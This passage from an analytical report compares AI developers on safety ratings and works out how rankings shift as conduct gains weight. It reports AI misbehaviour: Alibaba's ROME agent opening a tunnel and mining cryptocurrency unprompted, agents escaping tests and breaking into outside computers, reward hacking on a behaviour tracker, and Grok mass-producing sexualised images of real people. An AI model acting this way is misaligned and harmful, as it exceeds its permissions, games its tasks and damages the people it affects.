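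Releasing weights counts against a developer on the Institute's safeguards indicators, because people can then remove the safeguards, but helps it on user privacy. A hospital or law firm, for example, can run the model on its own computers without sending data to the developer. Reviewers had to decide for themselves how to balance the two.

Otherwise, the companies differ little on privacy. All eight train on users' inputs by default, though OpenAI and Google exempt business customers. Anthropic asked consumers to opt in until August 2025, when it switched to an opt-out. Alibaba offers no way to opt out.

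Google DeepMind has an advantage in watermarking. Its SynthID system marks text and images as AI-generated. OpenAI attaches metadata to images, which users can strip out, and has no watermark for text. Meta labels and marks the realistic images its assistant makes. The Institute found no such measures at Anthropic or xAI.

It recorded a "yes" for all three Chinese companies because a 2025 national standard requires them to label AI-generated content, and the government has acted against firms that don't comply. A legal duty is decent evidence that a company labels its content, but weaker than finding the watermark in its output.

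### What the incident indicator adds

The new indicator on major incidents records publicly reported cases of serious harm, or potential harm, and how the company responded. Cases involving American companies include Grok's mass production of sexualised images, lawsuits over deaths linked to OpenAI's and Google's chatbots, and a child-safety verdict against Meta. The Institute reports that incidents lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong benchmark results.

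xAI shows the effect most clearly. Its published benchmark averages are equal to Google DeepMind's or better, so its F must come from the other five indicators, and the reviewers' criticism concentrated on the images. The missing watermarks and xAI's military work may also have counted against it. Had xAI received Google DeepMind's C, its overall score would have been about a third of a point higher, at roughly 0.98, and it would have finished fifth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

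The incidents can't explain the whole order, because on incidents alone Google DeepMind would have fallen below Alibaba Cloud. Google's entry includes several lawsuits over suicides, while Alibaba's has only the well-handled case of the model that started mining cryptocurrency without permission during a training run. Alibaba also did better on the benchmarks, and nothing in the published evidence obviously outweighs both advantages. The panel may have been impressed by Google's watermarking, or put off by American claims that Alibaba helps the Chinese military, which Alibaba denies. Reviewers may also have given Google credit for its general reputation as a careful company.

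The entries are uneven. Anthropic and Alibaba disclosed their own incidents (Anthropic's was a hacking campaign that used Claude), while lawsuits, prosecutors and journalists revealed most of the others. DeepSeek's entry includes cyberattacks against the company, which are weak evidence of how safe its models are. Alibaba's entry cites survey answers about emergency drills and tested rollbacks, but Alibaba did not return the survey. Those answers probably belong to Z.ai, whose incident response the Institute praises elsewhere. If reviewers took them as Alibaba's, they may have scored Alibaba too high and Z.ai too low.

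### Military use

The indicator on military use seems to have affected the order less. All five American developers now do defence work, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have dropped or relaxed earlier bans. The evidence on the Chinese developers is mostly allegations by the US government. Z.ai and Alibaba deny these allegations, and DeepSeek has not responded to them.

In their comments, the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran, which Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied. Anthropic also refused a Pentagon contract allowing any lawful use of its models, because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then declared it a supply-chain risk. One reviewer praised the two limits. Anthropic kept first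 place despite the criticism, and it probably attracted more comment because there was more to comment on.

The two new indicators can't be the whole cause of xAI's fall in the overall index since the winter. Its score dropped by 0.52, and because the index averages six domains, xAI lost about 3.1 grade points in total. Current Harms could account for all of that only if xAI had previously held at least a B there. Meta's score rose from 1.10 in the Future of Life Institute's winter edition to 1.32 in the summer edition, the first to count its child-safety verdict.

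### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

Benchmarks and incidents mostly concern models. For the behaviour of the companies themselves, one place to look is the set of eight promises that leading developers made to the White House in 2023. Seven companies signed in July of that year, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They agreed to:

- attack their own models to find weaknesses, and let outsiders do so;
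- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward people who report vulnerabilities;
- develop watermarks;
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do;
- research risks to society;
- help address society's greatest challenges.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the original text. For instance, a company met the indicator on empowering its trust and safety team if it named such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, and the whole group settled disagreements.

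OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta tied for fifth with 66.7%. The average was about 53%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The study does not cover xAI or any Chinese developer, since none of them had signed.

The differences at the top are tiny. OpenAI met 25 indicators, Anthropic 24 and Google 23. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or about seven per company, so a lead of one indicator doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises better than Anthropic did. Meta's deficit is more solid. It met 20 indicators and scored zero on protecting model weights, as did ten other companies. (The paper gives the average for that promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible if eleven companies scored zero and nobody else scored above 66.7%.)

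The researchers used only information that the companies had published by the end of 2024. They excluded news reports, leaks and outside analysis because they thought it fairer for each company to control its own score. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise and published nothing about it. The researchers acknowledge this, and that a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights.

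The method is also generous to companies that publish something. The researchers gave a company the point for taking a relevant step, even if it had also done something contradictory. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the paper notes that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who could use court records, counted child safety against Meta.

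The two ratings also conflict on watermarking. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks, while the Institute rated it "none found". The promise covered only audio and visual content, and Wang and colleagues gave full marks to companies that make no audio or image models. Anthropic presumably benefited from this rule. Without the four watermarking indicators, it would have met 20 of 26, or 76.9%, almost level with Google.

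Some indicators do measure what the companies did. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models, and only those two had tested for all the risks named in the promise. But a company that did the work and described it badly would get the same score as one that did nothing. The rating therefore measures conduct as companies disclose it, which makes it similar to the transparency index that Wang and colleagues used as a template.

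### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard was a more direct attempt to rate what companies do. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes how he listed actions developers could take to improve safety, then evaluated the developers against the list. He ran the scorecard alone and without funding. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* announced a replacement he had redone from scratch, so scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

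AI Lab Watch (2025) has seven categories. These are its weights and its scores in July 2025, without Microsoft, which scored 3% overall:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 8% |
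| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **1%** |

Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working against its safety measures. Stein-Perlman gave scheming a fifth of the total weight, but no company scored above 8%, so it hardly affects the order. The same goes for extreme security, which means protecting models even from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic and OpenAI each got more than three quarters of their points from risk assessment and safety research combined, and Google DeepMind got almost three quarters.

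Research accounted for about 2.7 points of Google DeepMind's 3.6-point lead over OpenAI. Google DeepMind also scored 26% for planning, where OpenAI scored zero. Chatbot tests don't measure a company's research or planning, which helps to explain why Google DeepMind does so much better here than on the benchmarks. xAI got most of its 3% from sharing information about risks, so even in this scorecard its small lead over DeepSeek comes largely from disclosure.

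A later version has slightly different scores. OpenAI gained on risk assessment and misuse, while Google DeepMind fell from 56% to 52% on research. If the weights and the other categories stayed the same, its lead over OpenAI shrank to about two points. Stein-Perlman then announced that he had stopped maintaining the site as of September 2025, so it doesn't cover anything the companies did in 2026.

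He had doubts about the numbers from the start. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he mostly saw the site as a collection of information, though he thought the scores were much better than any substitute then available. One commenter objected that it was silly to give a score based on guesswork and asked what 100% would mean. That is a fair complaint about the percentages, but it matters less for the order at the top, where the gaps are several points wide, than for the order of xAI and DeepSeek.

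The Future of Life Institute used his list of safety research, along with newer papers, for its Existential Safety domain, so the two ratings share some evidence there. They do not overlap in this way for Current Harms.

### Where the conduct ratings disagree

Places are again among those of the eight developers that each rating covers.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, Current Harms (2026) | Four benchmarks alone, average place (2026) | Wang and colleagues, promises kept (evidence to 2024) | AI Lab Watch (July 2025) |
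|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (B-) | 1 (2.1) | 2 (80.0%) | 1 (27%) |
| OpenAI | Joint 2 (C) | 2 (2.4) | 1 (83.3%) | 3 (17%) |
| Google DeepMind | Joint 2 (C) | 6 (5.8) | 3 (76.7%) | 2 (21%) |
| Meta | Joint 6 (D-) | Not rated | 4 (66.7%) | 4 (5%) |
| xAI | 8 (F) | 5 (5.0) | Not rated | 5 (3%) |
| Z.ai | Joint 4 (C-) | 4 (3.6) | Not rated | Not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | Joint 4 (C-) | 3 (2.9) | Not rated | Not rated |
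| DeepSeek | Joint 6 (D-) | 7 (6.3) | Not rated | 6 (1%) |

Anthropic is first or within one indicator of first in every column. The columns differ most on Google DeepMind. It ranks second or third in the ratings that assess what the company does, such as its research, but its model ranks sixth of seven on the benchmarks. Google's newer models had equally mixed results on Gray Swan's tracker.

The panel's Current Harms grades agree better with AI Lab Watch than with the benchmarks the panel was reading. For the five developers that all three cover, the rank correlation is 0.87 with AI Lab Watch and 0.62 with the benchmarks. Five developers are too few to prove much, but the result fits with reviewers judging companies partly on what they already knew about them, which would explain how Google DeepMind kept a C.

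xAI and DeepSeek swap places depending on whether incidents count. DeepSeek did clearly worse than xAI on two of the four benchmarks, was about level on the other two, and scored lower on AI Lab Watch, whereas xAI has by far the worse incident record. AI Lab Watch stopped before Grok's images became a scandal in January 2026, so its order for these two might well be different now.

Meta ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in Current Harms, but it has no benchmark scores there, and the other two ratings don't include those Chinese companies. So only one panel's judgement supports placing Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud ahead of Meta on conduct.

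## How the order changes as the weight on conduct rises

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded Meta and xAI above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on safety frameworks, but below them on current harms. A ranking that combines the two grades therefore depends on how much weight each gets. If only frameworks count, Meta is fourth of the eight developers and xAI is fifth. If only current harms count, Meta is joint sixth and xAI is last. The weights at which the order changes lie between these extremes and can be found with simple algebra.

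The Future of Life Institute publishes the grades but not the weights at which companies would swap places. The calculations below are this report's own and use the Summer 2026 edition unless otherwise noted.

### The blended score and the crossing weight

Give each company a document score D and a conduct score C, and let w be the share of the total that goes to conduct. The blended score is:

S = (1 − w)D + wC

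At w = 0 only the documents count, and at w = 1 only conduct does. Now take company A, with the better documents, and company B, with the better conduct. They tie when their blended scores are equal:

(1 − w)D_A + wC_A = (1 − w)D_B + wC_B

Moving the document scores to one side and the conduct scores to the other gives (1 − w)(D_A − D_B) = w(C_B − C_A). The value of w that solves this is the crossing weight:

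w* = (D_A − D_B) / [(D_A − D_B) + (C_B − C_A)]

Companies A and B tie when the weight on conduct equals A's lead on documents divided by the sum of that lead and B's lead on conduct. If A leads by one point on documents and B by three on conduct, B overtakes A once conduct makes up more than a quarter of the total. If A leads on both, the formula gives a number outside the range from 0 to 1, and the two companies never swap places.

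Weighting policy against conduct only works if both scores use the same scale. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind's framework 20%, and AI Lab Watch gave the company 21% for its actions, but these percentages measure different things, so their average would mean very little. The Future of Life Institute's grades avoid most of this problem because one panel graded all eight developers in both categories using the same set of letters. Its Safety Frameworks grade serves as the policy score (D) and its Current Harms grade as the conduct score (C).

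### The order at each weight

On the Institute's scale a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a C- 1.7, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F nothing. These are the blended scores at five weights:

| Developer | Frameworks only (w = 0) | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | Current harms only (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| OpenAI | 2.30 | 2.23 | 2.15 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
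| Google DeepMind | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| xAI | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Z.ai | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.70 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.70 |
| DeepSeek | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

xAI is the first to fall. It leads Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud by only 0.3 on frameworks and trails them by 1.7 on current harms, so the crossing weight is 0.3 / 2.0, or 0.15. Even someone who cares mostly about documents would therefore put xAI seventh, unless they gave conduct less than about a seventh of the total.

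Meta stays ahead of the same two Chinese companies for longer, until the weight on conduct reaches 0.5, because it leads them by 1.0 on frameworks and trails them by 1.0 on current harms. Equal weights, probably the most natural choice for someone with no strong view, put the three companies in a tie for fourth place. Above 0.5, Meta is sixth.

The last swap is at the bottom, where DeepSeek passes xAI at about 0.59.

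Only five of the 28 pairs among the eight companies swap order as the weight on conduct rises. Meta swaps with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and xAI swaps with those two and DeepSeek. These swaps are all among the five lowest-ranked companies, where they account for half of the ten pairs. Among the top three, Anthropic is first at every weight, and OpenAI stays ahead of Google DeepMind until only conduct counts, when they tie.

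Part of this depends on how the reviewers graded companies without a published framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none but got a D- rather than an F, which the Institute attributes to commitments they had signed and to their safety teams. If a missing framework scored zero, xAI would keep its place until conduct reached 0.37 of the total weight, and Meta until 0.63.

### What the letters hide

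Those crossing weights are less exact than they look, because each letter grade covers a band of scores and the number attached to it is the bottom of the band. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is graded C+, though it is much closer to a B-. xAI's 0.65 is an F, 0.05 short of a D-.

The domain grades seem to follow the same rule. If the Institute rounded them to the nearest letter, the average of a company's six domain letters would be above its published overall score about as often as below it. In the three most recent editions, the average is below the published score in 23 of 24 cases. The exception is DeepSeek in summer 2025, where the average is about 0.01 above it. The weakest companies' grades are weak evidence, because the score behind an F can't be lower than the F's own value. But the pattern also holds in all nine cases for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which almost never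 get an F.

Meta's C- for its framework could be anything from 1.7 to just under 2.0, and its D- for current harms anything from 0.7 to just under 1.0. Z.ai has a D- for its framework and a C- for current harms. Each company's lead in its stronger category could therefore be as small as 0.7 or as large as 1.3. If Meta's lead on frameworks is 0.7 and its deficit on current harms is 1.3, it falls below Z.ai when the weight on conduct passes 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.3) = 0.35. If the lead is 1.3 and the deficit is 0.7, it falls at 1.3 / (1.3 + 0.7) = 0.65.

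Either extreme occurs only if all four scores are at the edges of their bands that push the crossing in the same direction. If each score is equally likely to be anywhere in its band, there is about a 95% chance that Meta's crossing is between about 0.42 and 0.58.

xAI's position is less certain because an F, the widest band on the scale, covers every score from 0 to 0.7. Z.ai could overtake xAI at any weight on conduct from 0 to about 0.38. At the low end of that range, the two frameworks are practically level, and xAI falls behind as soon as conduct counts at all. DeepSeek could pass xAI at a weight as low as 0.23, or only draw level at 1.

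Rounding also hides any differences between companies with the same letter. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C for current harms. If Google DeepMind's unrounded score there were 0.1 higher than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's lead on frameworks were 0.3, they would swap places at a conduct weight of 0.75 instead of tying at 1. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have the same letters in both categories, so nobody outside the Institute can tell which should rank higher at any weight.

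Several parts of the order stay the same wherever the scores fall within their bands. Anthropic always ranks first. Google DeepMind and OpenAI always rank above the other five companies, because both score at least 2.0 in each column and the other five score below 2.0 in both. Meta always ranks above xAI, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud always rank above DeepSeek.

### Other choices of column

The Institute's Information Sharing column, which mostly covers disclosure, can also serve as the document score in place of Safety Frameworks. In that column, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI all get a D, and Meta gets only a D+. xAI then ties with the two Chinese companies at w = 0 and ranks behind them at every higher weight, while Meta falls behind them at w = 0.23. If the two document columns are averaged, xAI falls behind at about w = 0.08 and Meta at about w = 0.39.

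The definition of conduct matters more. Running a safety test is conduct, so the Risk Assessment domain could count too. Meta got a D+ there, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got an F. If the conduct score is the average of Risk Assessment and Current Harms, Meta has 1.0 and the two Chinese companies have 0.85. Meta then leads on both documents and conduct, so it stays ahead of them at every weight. Even if rounding has hidden the largest possible advantage for Z.ai, Z.ai could not overtake Meta below a conduct weight of about two thirds.

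It is reasonable to define conduct with or without testing. Testing is one of the most useful things a developer can do before releasing a model, but most of the evidence on it comes from the companies' own accounts, so it is partly disclosure. Meta falls to sixth place only if conduct is limited to how models behave, how companies respond to harm and how the military uses the products. If testing counts as conduct, Meta stays fourth.

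xAI falls either way. With testing included, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud pass it at about 0.38 rather than 0.15, and DeepSeek only catches up with it at 1.

### Raising the weight in the whole index

The two-column calculation leaves out four of the Institute's six domains. Another approach keeps all six, raises the weight on Current Harms above its present one sixth, and splits the rest equally among the other five.

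The weight on current harms at which Z.ai overtakes Meta depends on each company's average on the other five domains. The published scores give that average more precisely than the letter grades would. If S is the overall score and C the Current Harms score, the average of the other five is (6S − C) / 5. For Meta that is (6 × 1.32 − 0.7) / 5, or 1.44, and for Z.ai it is (6 × 0.88 − 1.7) / 5, or 0.72. Meta therefore leads by about 0.73 on the other five domains and trails by 1.0 on current harms, so Z.ai overtakes it when the weight on current harms passes 0.73 / 1.73, or about 0.42.

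At that point Current Harms would count two and a half times as much as it does now, and each other domain would shrink from 16.7% to about 11.6%. Alibaba Cloud passes Meta at almost the same weight. Allowing for the range of scores each letter grade covers, Z.ai and Meta change places at a weight between about 0.38 and 0.49. This range is narrower than in the two-column version because the published overall scores rule out some of the domain scores that the letter grades allow.

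Meta's entire 0.44 lead over Z.ai in the published index comes from the four domains outside the two columns, chiefly Risk Assessment and Governance, where Meta has a D+ in each and Z.ai an F. In the two columns, Meta's letter grades of C- and D- add up to the same as Z.ai's D- and C-. Some of what the other four domains cover is also conduct, so the 0.42 threshold applies to the weight on Current Harms, not to the weight on conduct as a whole.

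xAI is already behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the published order. It would be ahead of them only if Current Harms counted for less than about 4%. DeepSeek passes xAI at about 0.34, roughly twice the present weight.

Six months earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition, xAI was fourth with 1.17, just ahead of Z.ai on 1.12 and Meta on 1.10, despite an F for current harms. By the same method, xAI would have been behind Z.ai and Meta if that domain had counted for about 21% rather than 16.7%, and last of the eight companies at 28%. Readers could not see this from the overall grades, because xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek all got a D.

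### Three editions compared

The crossings could be a fluke of a single edition. In the Future of Life Institute's earlier Summer 2025 edition, which covered seven companies and listed Z.ai under its old name, Zhipu AI, the order barely depended on the weight given to conduct.

| Swap on the letter grades | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai passes xAI | Never | 0.38 | 0.15 |
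| DeepSeek passes xAI | Never | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Z.ai passes Meta | Never | Never | 0.50 |
| Google DeepMind passes OpenAI | Never | At any weight above 0 | Ties at 1 |
| OpenAI passes Anthropic | At any weight above 0 | Never | Never |

Anthropic's lead is recent. In summer 2025 it and OpenAI both had a C for their frameworks, but OpenAI had a B for current harms and Anthropic a B-, so any weight on conduct would have put OpenAI first. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also changed places. In winter all three companies had a C+ for frameworks, and Google DeepMind was ahead of OpenAI on current harms. By the following summer, Google DeepMind had lost that lead and fallen behind on frameworks.

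Meta's crossing with Z.ai is new. In both 2025 editions, Meta had a D+ in each column and Z.ai had lower grades. Meta's framework grade then rose to a C- and its current harms grade fell to a D-, while Z.ai's current harms grade rose from a D to a C-.

The next table gives the rank correlation between the framework grades and the current harms grades. Tied companies share the average of their ranks. The first figure covers every company in an edition, and the second leaves out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The last two columns give the same two figures for the seven companies in all three editions, since the Institute added Alibaba Cloud in winter 2025 and Mistral in summer 2026.

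| Edition | All companies | Without the top three | Same seven companies | Same seven, without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 0.96 (7 companies) | 1.00 (4) | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Winter 2025 | 0.65 (8) | −0.53 (5) | 0.73 | −0.39 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.74 (9) | 0.06 (6) | 0.76 | −0.32 |

Most of the 0.74 correlation comes from the same three companies leading both columns. If the columns agreed only on which three companies lead, and the order within the top three and among the rest were random, the correlation would still average about 0.68 with nine companies. With eight companies it would average 0.71, which is higher than the 0.65 in the winter edition.

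Without the top three companies, the correlation between framework grades and current-harms grades in summer 2026 falls to 0.06, and even that depends on Mistral, which got an F in both. If Mistral is also excluded, the correlation is −0.38, so the remaining companies with better frameworks were, if anything, slightly more likely to have worse grades for current harms.

I would not read much into the negative correlations. With five companies, shuffling the winter grades at random would give a correlation of −0.53 or lower one time in five. The perfect 1.00 from summer 2025 is also weak evidence, because it comes from only four companies in two tied pairs, xAI and Meta above Z.ai and DeepSeek, and would occur by chance one time in six. The safest reading is that in the last two editions the framework grades gave almost no indication of which companies below the top three did better on current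 harms.

It is also unclear why the columns agreed so well in summer 2025 and stopped agreeing afterwards. The companies may have changed, but the Institute also changed its method. In summer 2025, SaferAI analyzed the frameworks, and Current Harms included a contest in which people attacked AI agents and a Cisco test of how easily automated attacks could break models' safeguards. The winter edition dropped both and added the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks, and the next edition added incidents and military use. The panel went from six reviewers to eight and then to seven, and only four people served on all three panels.

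### One panel, two columns

The same panel graded frameworks and current harms, which probably makes the two columns of grades more similar than they would be with separate panels. A reviewer who considers Anthropic careful may grade it a little generously in both. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments and that letting them choose their own weights makes grades less consistent. It doesn't say which reviewers graded which domains, so outsiders can't check how many graded both.

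Ratings from separate groups provide a partial check. SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's rankings of the five American developers have a rank correlation of 0.7, but they give the same position only to Anthropic and xAI, at the two ends. Neither group covers Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, so their ratings can't be used to check the changes in order that matter most.

Gray Swan's tracker of model behaviour does include Z.ai. On reward hacking, iAfrica reports, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, while Z.ai's open-weight models were among the worst. xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9%. This is one test of newer models and doesn't measure everything the panel considered, but it gives some reason to doubt that Z.ai's conduct grade should be as far above Meta's as the panel put it. With a D instead of a C- for current harms, Z.ai would not pass Meta until conduct made up 77% of the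 score, and with a D- it would never pass Meta.

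## Which developers rise and which fall

xAI and Meta lose places as conduct counts for more, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud gain them, and the top three barely move. Some of the events behind these changes rest on much better evidence than others. A verdict, an independent investigation or a company's own admission is a finding. A claim in a lawsuit is only an allegation until a court has tested it, and lawsuits make up a large part of the record.

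The Future of Life Institute's grades use evidence up to 3 June 2026. They therefore leave out the incidents later that summer in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, with tools such as a web browser) escaped from tests at several companies and broke into other organisations' computers.

### xAI

xAI completed its safety framework in August 2025. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok did so on a huge scale. Press reports that the Institute gave its reviewers put the output at about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one 24-hour period. Researchers estimated a total of about 3 million in less than two weeks, some 23,000 of them depicting children.

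xAI first blamed the users. On 4 January it posted that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 15 January it announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Journalists then found that the separate Grok app would still make such images, which people could post on X. In March three teenagers sued, alleging that xAI's image generator had used photographs of them to produce child sexual abuse material. No court has ruled on that claim, but xAI's own announcement of 15 January concedes that Grok could edit images in this way.

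A rater who read only xAI's framework would have no reason to mark the company down for any of this. The framework treats misuse as severe if it causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and sexualised images of children don't count towards either number. Even on the risks it does cover, the framework commits xAI to little. The Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

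xAI's legal status is another case where the company's claims and its conduct came apart. It dropped its status as a benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to public as well as private aims, but still claimed that status in its lawsuit against OpenAI as late as May 2025.

xAI's military work is harder to judge. In December 2025 the Pentagon chose xAI to supply Grok-based tools on a platform for about 3 million military and civilian staff. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth about Grok's access to classified networks, citing its advice on committing murder and its images of children. A Pentagon official said that Grok was on the system but not yet in use. The Institute's summary describes xAI as committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", but its grading sheet attributes those words to Hegseth. The reviewers worked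 from the grading sheet, so the error probably did not affect xAI's grade.

### Meta

A New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and for endangering children. It ordered the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, $375 million in total, which works out to 75,000 violations. This is one of the few court findings against any of the eight developers.

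It is less clear how much the verdict has to do with AI. In court filings unsealed in January 2026, the state alleged that Mark Zuckerberg personally approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic and sexual purposes, despite repeated warnings from Meta's staff. A Meta spokesman said the state was "cherrypicking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". Before the trial, Meta asked the judge to bar any mention of AI chatbots. New Mexico's justice department describes the verdict as concerning Meta's platforms.

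The Institute's reviewers cited both the verdict and the companion chatbots. Someone rating Meta strictly as an AI developer might give the verdict less weight. The incidents also probably affect Meta's grade more than other companies' grades, because its model has no benchmark scores. If Meta had received a D+ for current harms instead of a D-, Z.ai would not overtake it until conduct made up 71% of the score, rather than half.

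Meta's framework improved, although reviewers thought it handled chemical and biological risks poorly. They also complained that Meta doesn't disclose its thresholds and gives its board no power over model releases. Like its main rivals, Meta has weakened its pause commitment.

The reviewers were harsher about how Meta treats dissent. They lowered its governance grade over its arbitration case against Sarah Wynn-Williams about her memoir, because Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement while its policy promised to protect people who speak up. The dispute is not about AI safety, but an employee worried about a model could reasonably take it as a warning against speaking up.

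In Meta's favour, its rewards for reporting vulnerabilities extend to catastrophic risks, and it ran more internal and external tests than before. It also told the Institute that it was writing a procedure for staff to report catastrophic risks or breaches of its framework, anonymously if they chose, with every report going to the chief AI officer. Until that procedure exists and someone has used it, it counts as written policy rather than conduct.

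Meta has also reversed its policy on military use. Its terms for the Llama models banned such use until November 2024, when it made an exception for American agencies, defence contractors and a few close allies. It later extended access to more allies, NATO and EU institutions. Meta and the defence company Anduril are developing headsets that soldiers could use to order drone strikes by voice and eye movement, subject to approval from the chain of command. Meta says the change is its duty as "a proud American company". All five American developers have taken defence work, so this does little to distinguish Meta from the others.

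KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), published after the grading, reports that Meta has said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Even if that lowered Meta's grade for current harms to an F, its overall score would drop by less than 0.17, and it would stay ahead of Z.ai, which it leads by 0.44.

### Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rise mainly because there is little on record against them, which doesn't show that they behave well. Neither company has a safety framework, nor does DeepSeek. The Institute attributes the grades of all three largely to Chinese regulation, and its reviewers described leaving the control of highly advanced AI to government guidance as "complete passivity".

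Alibaba's one AI incident had only a mild effect on the company's grade. During a routine training run, an experimental agent called ROME began probing Alibaba's internal networks without being instructed to. It opened a tunnel from an Alibaba server to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The researchers running the experiment did not notice, but Alibaba's firewall flagged bursts of suspicious outgoing traffic that kept coinciding with particular training episodes. The team then described the incident in its research paper.

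This was a smaller forerunner of the breakouts that American companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. Nothing in the Institute's account suggests that ROME harmed anyone outside Alibaba, but that may have been partly luck, since an agent that could open a tunnel to the internet could presumably have used the tunnel for other things.

DeepSeek's clearest failure was in ordinary computer security. The security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million records, including users' chats in plain text and keys to other DeepSeek systems. DeepSeek had no security contact, so Wiz tried mass emails and guessed LinkedIn profiles. DeepSeek never replied, but it locked the database within about half an hour.

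China's National Cyber Security Information Centre publicly named Z.ai's chatbot Qingyan for collecting more information than users had authorised. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a newspaper's request for comment.

The American government's claims about military ties are weaker evidence than these cases, and they vary among themselves:

- **Z.ai** has been on a US export blacklist since January 2025, with ten affiliated entities, for "advancing" China's military modernisation. The company said that the decision lacked "a factual basis".
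- **Alibaba** faces a Pentagon recommendation to list it as a company that aids the Chinese military, and a White House memo alleging that it supports operations against American targets. The *Financial Times*, which reported the memo, could not verify it. Alibaba called the claims "completely false". Its joint venture with the state arms maker Norinco, founded in 2015, is not in dispute.
- **DeepSeek** has not responded to an American official's claim that it gave China's military and intelligence services more than access to its open models. As of June 2026 it was on no American trade blacklist.

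Norinco has also shown a self-driving military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's model. This is weak evidence about DeepSeek's conduct, because anyone can download the weights without the company's help. Only the official's claim, if true, would show that DeepSeek itself was involved.

All of Google DeepMind's listed incidents and two of OpenAI's five come from lawsuits, but none of those listed for the three Chinese companies do. Families who believe a chatbot contributed to a death can sue in American courts, and state attorneys general can demand documents. Even if comparable cases existed in China, few would reach an American rater. The middling conduct grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud therefore deserve less confidence than xAI's F.

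Alibaba's good benchmark results may also be out of date. The reviewers saw scores for Qwen3.6, but Zvi's newsletter lists Qwen4 Max among the new models of November 2026 (*AI #195*).

### OpenAI before June 2026

Reviewers judged OpenAI's testing the broadest of any company's, and OpenAI regularly reports on how it has disrupted malicious uses of its models. But it also has by far the longest list of alleged harms. The Institute's grading sheet covers five cases.

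| Case | What others allege | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonings in South Korea | Prosecutors say a woman asked ChatGPT about lethal mixtures of alcohol and sedatives before serving laced drinks to three men, two of whom died | None recorded |
| Shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada | Twelve employees reportedly flagged the attacker's chats and recommended calling the police, but the company only banned the account | First defended its decision; later apologised and changed its rules |
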